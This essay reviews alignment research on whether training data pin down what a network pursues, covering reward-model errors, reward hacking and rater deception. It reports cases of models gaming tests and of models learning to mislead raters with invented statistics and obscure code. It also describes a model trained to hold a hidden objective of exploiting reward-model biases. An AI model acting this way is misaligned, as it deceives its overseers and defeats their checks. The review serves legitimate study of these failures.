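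But the caterer knew the dieter's whole policy, whereas developers see only how a network behaves in training and in tests. They worry that two policies could behave the same way there and differently later. The AI researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2022), gives a simple example in *Reward is not the optimization target*. Suppose an agent gets a reward for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in its training environment. Training then favours reaching red objects exactly as strongly as reaching the goal.

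Amin and Singh exposed this kind of ambiguity by moving the walls of a maze, and developers can do the same by adding red objects that aren't the goal. But developers can't safely create every situation, such as one in which a network could actually switch off its own monitoring.

### What networks tend to learn

The theorems also count every function that fits the data, however unlikely a network is to learn it. Suppose developers train a network on a thousand photos labelled "cat" or "no cat", then show it twenty new ones. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to label the new photos, and each is consistent with all the old labels. If training were equally likely to produce any of these labellings, the network would have about a one-in-a-million chance of getting all twenty right. Trained networks do far better, because training is much more likely to produce some functions than others.

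Carlsmith makes a similar comparison about motives in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, an essay he wrote shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic. Image classifiers make some mistakes no person would, but they can still be reliable enough to use, even on images unlike their training data. An AI system with strange motives might likewise behave well enough in the situations it actually meets.

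Many functions fit the data, so a network's learning biases matter, but this doesn't show that they lead to bad results. The cat photos are reassuring partly because people can check the new labels. When raters can't tell a good answer from one that only looks good, developers can't check in the same way whether the network has learned to aim for good answers or for approval. They also can't simply rely on a bias towards simplicity, because it fails to single out the sensible account of a person. That result doesn't settle the matter for networks, though, since training doesn't search for the shortest program.

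TurnTrout suggests that training has a different bias, and most easily changes a network in ways that build on concepts it already has. Someone who already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can learn to run from large furry animals in general. If networks learn like this, what they come to pursue depends heavily on the concepts they had before anyone rewarded them.

### Small errors in a reward model

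The theorems assume unlimited data, and developers never have that. This is the difference that makes matters worse.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) bases its analysis on the reward model rather than the network that developers train with it. The paper works out when the policy that scores highest under a reward model R̂ must also be good under the true reward function R, given that R̂ is close to R on average. Lukas, who wrote the paper with Leon Lang, Joar Skalse and three others, summarises it in a post.

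Let D be the distribution of the training data, which gives each pair of state and action its share. The average error is small if

E_D |R̂(s, a) − R(s, a)| ≤ ε × range(R),

where range(R) is the difference between the highest and lowest true rewards. The paper measures regret on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. It calls D *safe*, for a given ε and a regret limit L, if every reward model with an error this small leads only to policies with regret below L.

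The first result is encouraging. If D gives every state and action some share, then D is safe for a small enough ε. But "small enough" depends on the rarest item in the data. The paper guarantees safety when

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × range(J)/range(R) × (smallest share in D) × L,

where J is a policy's expected return, and no guarantee can improve on this by more than a factor of √2. Since (1 − γ) × range(J) is never more than range(R), the limit is at most the smallest share times L/√2. If the rarest step makes up a millionth of the data and L is 0.1, the average error has to be below about 0.00000007 of the range.

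Suppose that developers choose ε in advance. If some policy has regret of at least L, and the states and actions it visits make up less than ε of the data, then D is unsafe. This is because a reward model could give the highest reward to everything this policy does and be right about everything else. Its average error would be small because it would be wrong only about rare items, but the bad policy would score highest.

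Lukas gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. A harmful answer can take many forms, including one with a cat emoji in place of every space, and some of them will hardly ever appear in the data. Suppose a refusal is worth 1, a harmful answer is worth 0, and harmful answers with cat emoji make up a thousandth of the data. A reward model that scores these answers 1.1 and all others correctly has an average error of only 0.0011. The policy that maximises this model's score always gives a harmful answer with cat emoji, so its regret is 1.

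Collecting different data may not help. If a hundred harmful styles never overlap, at least one makes up 1% or less of whatever data the developers choose. The paper proves that every possible D is then unsafe if ε is 1%.

The usual penalty for drifting from the original model doesn't rule this out either. The paper shows that comparisons of the original model's own answers are unsafe if that model gives every answer some probability but, for each prompt, makes some bad answer sufficiently unlikely. Suppose the original model gives a bad answer once in a million tries, every other answer has a learned reward of 1, and the penalty has a weight of 0.1. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/0.1) and rescales the results to add up to one. If the reward model mistakenly assigns the bad answer a reward of 2.6, the trained model will give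 it about 90% of the time, even though raters would have seen it only about twice in a million comparisons.

These are worst-case results, which count data as unsafe if it allows even one bad reward model, no matter how unlikely training is to produce that model. Lukas expects deep learning to do better than the worst case and calls the results weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes uses. The problem also differs from the ambiguity in the earlier theorems, because a small average error could still lead to a terrible policy even if raters were perfectly accurate and the true reward were fully identifiable.

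### Does a network need to want anything like reward?

Even a perfect reward model wouldn't guarantee that the network pursues what the reward model measures. The analogy assumes that training gives the network an aim resembling a reward function, but TurnTrout argues that this misunderstands what reward does. His 2022 essay is about a family of methods, including the widely used PPO, that use rewards to make some actions more likely in similar situations.

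He imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot works, its network is processing information about rubbish and bins, so pressing the button mainly strengthens its tendencies to find and move rubbish. Even if the robot later discovers that the button changes its network, it has no obvious reason to press it, because training has never strengthened an interest in doing so.

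Training selects agents that get a lot of reward, but those agents don't necessarily have reward as their goal. TurnTrout points out that evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how well an organism spreads its genes, without producing animals that aim at it. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever reliably accompanies reward, like the red goal. We therefore can't conclude from high scores that a network has the goal its developers intended, or that its goal is reward.

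Other researchers think trained agents are more likely to aim for reward. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, Gwern has argued that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms produce agents that optimise reward. Theorems guarantee that some algorithms converge to the reward-maximising policy. TurnTrout answers that the theorems' conditions fail in the real world, where an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

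The dispute resumed when language models began to cheat on programming tasks. In *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, TurnTrout separates *reward optimisation* (pursuing the reward signal for its own sake) from *specification gaming* (finding an unintended way to score well). He classes nearly all the cheating so far as specification gaming, but admits that researchers cannot reliably test why a system acted as it did, because "different motivations can produce identical behavior".

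He also withdraws one of his earlier arguments. He had thought that agents would form other aims before they learned about reward, so wanting reward was unlikely to become their main aim. But language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen reward-seeking thoughts from the start. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a system that tampers with its reward signal and, more than 70% of the time, prefers a higher signal to completing the task.

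Commenters on the post disagreed about how much this matters. One argued that models such as OpenAI's o3 already want to "solve the task", in a sense that can include tampering with the tests, and that this is closer to wanting reward than to wanting what people intended. Another saw little practical difference, since a deployed system usually has no reward signal to seize. A third replied that systems may keep learning after deployment, and that developers who expected a literal reward-seeker would work harder to protect the reward mechanism. A fourth found literal reward-seeking quite plausible, given how many people become addicted to drugs.

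If TurnTrout is right, the question of which reward function a network has acquired may have no good answer. The analogy would then lose a premise, but most of the danger would remain, because many different bundles of habits could produce the same high scores. Developers would still not know which bundle their network had or what it would do in an unfamiliar situation.

### Looking inside

Developers can read every weight in a network they have trained, whereas nobody can read the porter's neurons in full. They can also run the network as often as they like in any situation they can simulate. The theorem doesn't rule out learning something from the weights, just as it didn't for the code of Alice's poker program.

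This is difficult because the weights have no labels. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong distinguishes between knowing what a system does, knowing the algorithm that produces its behaviour, and knowing what each part of the algorithm means. If we divided an algorithm into parts for beliefs, preferences and choosing actions, we could often swap the labels for beliefs and preferences without changing the shape of the diagram. We could also treat those two parts as simple connections and assign everything else to choosing actions. This is simpler because we no longer have to say where each part ends, but we learn as little from it as from the theory that the dieter acts by fixed habit.

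A commenter on *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* gives a starker example, using two chess programs. One picks the move with the highest score. The other reverses the sign of every score and picks the lowest. Both make the same moves, so the difference doesn't matter to an opponent. If the second program runs on a machine that also stores plus and minus the other way round, the same wires are active in both machines, and inspecting them won't show which program is rational and which is anti-rational.

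Developers need to know whether a hospital robot tracks the condition of the samples or the nurse's opinion of them, because the two can differ. Armstrong suggests adding assumptions about beliefs and preferences, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. Researchers can also alter the part of the network that seems to represent intact samples while leaving the part for the nurse's opinion alone. If the robot then delivers a different tray, that is evidence that it tracks the samples' condition, assuming the researchers altered what they meant to alter.

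### What human text might supply

In *Is my result wrong*, Armstrong proposes that the normative assumptions people share come from mental modules that evolution made similar in everyone. Let E_H(h) be what a person H concludes about someone's preferences from a record h of their behaviour. If H and J both observe K, then

E_H(h) ≈ E_J(h) ≈ E_K(h*),

where h* is K's own record, which includes private thoughts. The two observers roughly agree with each other and with K. Armstrong therefore thinks that his theorem and its critics are both right, since people who read each other's values don't rely on behaviour alone.

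A language model might acquire something like this module from pretraining, when it learns to predict human writing, because people constantly write about what others want and which of their own choices they regret. Carlsmith defends a version of this idea against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current methods will give AI systems strange, inhuman drives. He points out that language models learn early what honesty and helpfulness are, which makes these concepts more likely to shape their motives. By contrast, evolution couldn't have made humans directly want genetic fitness, because until recently no human had the concept.

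Pretraining could also change which explanations count as simple. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the length of explanations in an ordinary programming language, which has no short expression for "what she would want if she had seen the samples". A network that has already learned this concept from text may need only a small adjustment to use it. In effect, pretraining gives the network a language in which some sensible explanations are short. The inference still depends on a normative assumption, but that assumption now comes from the people who wrote the pretraining text.

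A defender of the theorem can reply that writing is behaviour too, like the dieter's requests and groans, so different values could produce the same writing. A million people might write that they regret eating cake because they all regret it or because they all enjoy writing such sentences.

The theorem is about which explanations are possible, not which ones a network is likely to learn. Nothing in it suggests that a network trained on human writing will give much weight to the explanation that people just like typing the word "regret". In *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning*, Armstrong guesses that a machine would need only a few added assumptions to learn values from human data, though perhaps more than some optimists believe. One obstacle is that writers seldom spell out these assumptions, because their human readers already share them.

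A network can understand what people value without pursuing it, which is a more serious problem for the optimistic reply. Armstrong also stresses, in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, that predicting what people will do is a different task from working out what would satisfy them. Besides goodness, human text describes flattery, cheating, how to impress an examiner and, as TurnTrout mentions, the stereotype of the clever AI that is always after reward. Pretraining probably makes a bizarre aim, such as spoiling blood samples for fun, much less likely. But it makes the concepts of goodness and approval both readily available, so it is less clear that pretraining favours goodness over approval.

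The shared assumptions may also stop working when they are most needed. Armstrong expects human judgements about preferences to fail for very unusual minds, such as people who have modified themselves or merged with AI systems. He therefore agrees with his critics about people judging other people, but thinks the theorem matters more for a powerful AI that could transform the world in unpredictable ways.

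Carlsmith doesn't rely entirely on pretraining either. He finds it quite plausible that the motives of current systems would look alien if we understood them properly. His optimism rests more on requiring less of a system's motives. A system that optimises the distant future according to its own values might need almost exactly the right ones, but a system could follow instructions and refuse to seize power for many different reasons. Ambiguity about its motives would then be harmless if every motive training is likely to produce leads to safe behaviour in the situations the system encounters. Even so, he thinks it would be extremely dangerous to depend on strange motives to restrain a system smarter than people.

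### What survives

The theorems support a narrower conclusion about trained networks than the analogy suggests. If pursuing goodness and pursuing approval would earn the same score on every training example, the scores can't lead a network to one rather than the other. Where raters make mistakes, pursuing approval earns the higher score. This is true however closely networks resemble people, and whether or not they contain anything like a reward function. The results about learned rewards also apply, since they already cover finite errors and an optimised policy. Under their conditions, a low average error on the training data can't guarantee good behaviour where those data are sparse.

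None of these theorems addresses how likely training is to produce each aim that fits the data. They therefore don't show that a network might acquire any such aim, or that it will probably acquire a bad one. To find out, researchers have to train networks on data that fit more than one aim, then test them in situations where those aims lead to different behaviour.

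## Experiments in which the training data leave the target open

Reward models make such a test simple, because researchers can train many of them on the same ratings and compare their scores for new answers. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, varying only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same human comparisons, which gave them 25 reward models for each task and model size.

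The 25 models were about equally good at predicting held-out comparisons. On summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 new summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. The same happened with chatbot replies, and at every model size. Some of these choices may have been near ties, but the outputs a model scored highest got clearly lower scores from models with different pretraining than from models that shared its pretraining. So part of what each model rewarded came from its pretraining seed rather than from the raters.

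According to the theorem about Boltzmann-rational comparisons, unlimited comparisons of every possible answer would have left only one unknown constant per prompt. That constant would have made a median across models meaningless, so Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty that pulled the two rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero. The rest of the disagreement arose because the comparisons didn't cover the new answers well enough, so it is evidence of too little data rather than of an ambiguity that would remain with unlimited data.

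Averaging several reward models can cancel errors that differ between them, but not errors they share. Summaries picked by an average of five models with different pretraining beat the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a typical single model. But after reinforcement learning against the combined chatbot reward, about half of the answers were lists. In the human data, lists made up about 8% of the preferred answers and about 8% of the rejected ones, so the raters had shown no overall preference for them. Summaries similarly doubled in length. Other language models judged the outputs, so the experiment doesn't show how much human raters would have minded.

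### Qualities that usually come together

Answers that follow instructions well also tend to be truthful, which makes it hard to learn how much a rater cares about each. Suppose an answer gets a score from 0 to 5 for both qualities, and the reward is

r = ¼ × truthfulness + ¾ × instruction-following.

If the two scores were always equal, any other pair of weights adding up to one would give exactly the same rewards. Boltzmann-like mistakes wouldn't help identify the weights, because the reward gaps between answers would also be the same. The weights matter when the scores differ. With weights of 0.25 on truthfulness and 0.75 on instruction-following, an answer that scores 5 for truthfulness and 2 for instruction-following gets a reward of 2.75, and one that scores 2 and 4 gets 3.5. Swapping the weights changes the rewards to 4.25 and 2.5, which reverses the order.

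Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025), using real answers from the UltraFeedback dataset. They calculated the preferences from the formula above, so there were no rater errors, and trained standard reward models whose only input was the text. They varied how strongly the two qualities were correlated in training, then tested each model on new answers with the same correlation and on answers where the correlation was negative.

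| Correlation in training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same correlation | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy, negative correlation | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

Accuracy fell by almost seven points on the reversed data, but a developer who tested only on data like the training data would see a drop of less than two. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, so the third column is close to ordinary practice. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that this is still a problem of limited data, because some answers separate the two qualities even at a correlation of 0.9, and only a perfect correlation would make the weights unidentifiable.

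They also state conditions under which comparisons do determine how raters would choose between answers that nobody has rated:

- *Consistency*: the label in the data is the choice that this person would make when shown this pair.
- *Unconfoundedness*: which pairs people rate is unrelated to how they would choose.
- *Latent sufficiency*: a set of features captures everything about a prompt and answer that affects the reward.
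- *Latent positivity*: every combination of those features has some chance of appearing in the data.

Under these conditions, the average choice for a new pair equals the average choice for rated pairs with the same features. Sufficiency lets us replace the texts with their features, positivity guarantees that matching pairs exist, and unconfoundedness means that the people who rated those pairs choose like everyone else. The Bradley–Terry formula then turns the average choice into a difference in reward.

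The theorem takes the features as given, but in practice a network has to learn them from the same comparisons. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar warn that the network may learn something like length instead. Even when the theorem holds, the data reveal only which answers raters would approve of. If raters can't tell a confident error from a truth, their choices depend on how true an answer sounds. A reward model trained on data that met all four conditions would then predict very accurately how much raters would like a convincing falsehood.

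Unconfoundedness fails easily when people write their own prompts. Medical experts, for example, ask more specialised questions than other users and may also prefer more jargon in the answers. To measure the effect of this kind of link, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which people judged some conversations for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Another team had added artificial labels for the missing judgements. When each standard appeared in training only with its own kind of prompt, every reward model scored just under 55% on the swapped combinations of prompt and standard, where guessing would score 50%. Mixing the prompts helped, and so did a training method that discouraged the network from encoding the rater's standard in its representation of a text. But these reward models were given each rater's standard, which most datasets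 don't record.

### What a reward model has learned to reward

Researchers can also examine a single reward model to see which features raise its scores. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, compared two versions of an open-source reward model, one of which had also trained on the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 Turbo label every text for 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the *target features*, which the training was meant to instil. The other 17, such as eloquence and a positive tone, were *spoiler features*, which a reward model might pick up by accident. They then fitted

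reward = constant for the pair + Σ β × (1 if the text has the feature, otherwise 0) + error,

where β now stands for the number of points a feature adds when the others stay the same.

Training on HH-RLHF raised the figure for harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered the figure for eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. An eloquent, harmful text would score 2.25 points more than an otherwise similar plain, harmless one before this training, and 1.28 points less after it. The ratings moved the reward model in the intended direction, but it still scored text somewhat higher for being eloquent.

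The reward model also disagreed with the human choice on 26% of the pairs it had trained on, which Revel and colleagues call *alignment resistance*. That name may be too harsh, because noise in the raters' choices could produce this much disagreement. If raters are Boltzmann-rational, as defined earlier, with β = 1 and a typical pair differs in return by about 1.05, they pick the worse answer 26% of the time, and a perfect reward model would disagree with them equally often. Revel and colleagues also suspect noise, since many pairs were hard to tell apart and GPT-4 Turbo labeled 73% of them as no different.

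Among the pairs where GPT-4 Turbo found a difference, it agreed with the raters on 86% of those that both versions of the reward model had ranked as the raters did, but on only 34% of those that both had ranked the other way. The raters may have made mistakes that the reward model and GPT-4 Turbo avoided. The two models could equally share a preference that the raters don't have, and we can't tell which from the comparisons alone.

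Revel and colleagues tested whether style itself changes the scores by having another language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning. Agreement with the raters fell from 74% to 71%. When the preferred text became less positive, the odds of a new disagreement rose by a factor of 1.13, which would turn a 10% chance into about 11%. This is better evidence than the regression because rewriting changes the tone while leaving most of the content alone.

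The results depend on GPT-4 Turbo's labels, some of which changed when Revel and colleagues used a different language model. A text that GPT-4 Turbo labeled "harmless" may not be harmless. Calling eloquence a spoiler is also a normative assumption, since a rater may reasonably value good writing.

### Separating the causes of a rating from the rest

If reward models pick up incidental features, developers could try to remove those features during training. Some earlier methods required developers to name each feature in advance. For example, one gave length a separate score that developers could then discard. Other methods tried to filter out irrelevant information without such a list. The method in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also needs no list, but it explicitly separates the irrelevant information from the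 rest.

The reward model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, h, and splits h into a "causal" part, z_c, and a "non-causal" part, z_nc. Only z_c feeds into the reward. A second network is trained to predict the raters' choices from z_nc, and the split is adjusted during training to make this network fail. The two parts together must be enough to reconstruct h, so the model can't discard information. A penalty also limits how much information z_c can hold. The aim is a reward that doesn't change when only the non-causal features do.

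Yang and colleagues report more accurate reward models, and better language models trained with them, on mathematics and dialogue. They also report less sensitivity to length and flattery. This suggests that standard training teaches reward models features that aren't needed to predict the ratings.

But the method has no independent way to determine which features ought to count. Suppose raters prefer longer answers even when the extra length adds nothing. Length then helps predict their choices, so training favors including it in z_c, and the second network adds pressure to remove it from z_nc. The limit on information might still exclude length if length helps only a little, but the limit could exclude a subtle sign of truthfulness for the same reason. In this method, "causal" means causing the rater's choice. A feature that fools raters does cause their choices, so removing it requires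 evidence from outside the ratings.

### More convincing, but no more correct

To observe approval diverging from goodness, researchers need tasks where they know the right answer and the raters don't. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two such tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a puzzle. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer, with access to the story, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. Raters earned more for correct judgements.

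The researchers trained one version of the question-answering model with a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments, and another with a reward model built from general chatbot preferences. In a pilot study for the programming task, people mostly ran a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each puzzle. This reward correlated with the human verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two humans. Correctness correlated with the human verdicts at only 0.49.

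| Training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so its figures aren't simply a result of the model failing on different questions. In the first setting, the raters ended up doing worse than chance. Lang and colleagues call this pattern deceptive inflation.

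The raters' comments and the outputs show how this happened. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, they were consistent and cited invented statistics that looked authoritative. Training also made the model's programs harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the first test the rater tried.

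Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones, so laziness doesn't explain the errors. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the model became more accurate and its mistakes misled people far less often. They also tried a detector based on a network's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at recognising faulty programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but here it did little better than guessing.

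The results also show why it is hard to correct for raters' mistakes. Suppose that 35% of the programs are correct, and that raters approve 80% of the correct ones and 29.6% of the wrong ones, or about 47% overall. If training raises the approval rate for wrong programs to 47.9% and changes nothing else, overall approval rises to 59.1%. Developers who still used the old error rate would calculate that (0.591 − 0.296)/(0.8 − 0.296) = 59% of the programs were now correct, although the true share was still 35%. The theorem about known beliefs avoids this problem by requiring what a rater believes about each possible output. An average error rate isn't enough, because training changes which mistakes raters see in the programs.

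### A dispute about the missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later criticized the question-answering results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They inspected the code and found that neither reward model ever saw the story. The language model being trained saw only the beginning, fewer than 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) of stories that average about 5,000. GPT-4o, another language model, judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. In their own run of the original setup, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

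Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with general preferences. They used a newer language model that reasoned before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed around 50%. They conclude that bugs probably inflated the reported effects, though they accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

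*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. They say that shortening texts is common in popular training software, and that they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. Their original paper hadn't mentioned either choice. The second choice is hard to reconcile with their test, in which the raters had the story and three minutes to look through it.

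The new experiment doesn't fully explain the old result either. Chandna and colleagues attribute the original fall in accuracy entirely to the missing text. But when they removed the text again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance instead of falling, so the choice of language model or the added reasoning must matter too. They also didn't repeat the test with human raters, so they haven't shown how convincing people would find the repaired model's remaining mistakes.

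A reward model without the story can't distinguish a true answer from a false one with an equally good argument. The experiment therefore shows what training does when the reward can't depend on how good the answer is. It is much weaker evidence about training with a reward model that can check the answer. The programming result is more convincing. The software cut off roughly a third of the puzzles and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

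Simulated raters show the same problem in a simpler form. Lang and Forré describe an experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which an artificial overseer couldn't tell whether an agent had reached a diamond (good) or a ghost (bad), and the agent learned to approach the ghost.

### Finding out what a trained model is after

None of these experiments shows whether a model has a general aim of winning approval or only a collection of habits that win it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) investigated this question in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They first trained a model on invented documents about the biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of those biases. This second stage was consistent with the model learning either separate habits or a general aim of getting high scores from reward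 models. The model went on to exploit biases that it had never been rewarded for exploiting, which favours the general aim.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. Three discovered its aim, using methods that included searching the training data and examining the model's internal activity. The fourth team failed; it could only send the model prompts and read its replies. The experiment shows that access to a model's training data and internal activity can reveal an aim that a team missed through conversation alone. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such an aim, because the researchers had trained the model to have it.

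Other researchers have tried to infer a reward function from a language model's outputs alone, as Ng and Russell did from demonstrations. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz and colleagues (2024) applied inverse reinforcement learning to models trained to avoid toxic language. The reward functions they recovered predicted human preferences fairly well, but more than one fitted the outputs. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) uses a Bayesian method that assigns probabilities to a range of reward functions. More outputs can narrow that range, but they can't change the odds between reward functions that predict the same outputs.
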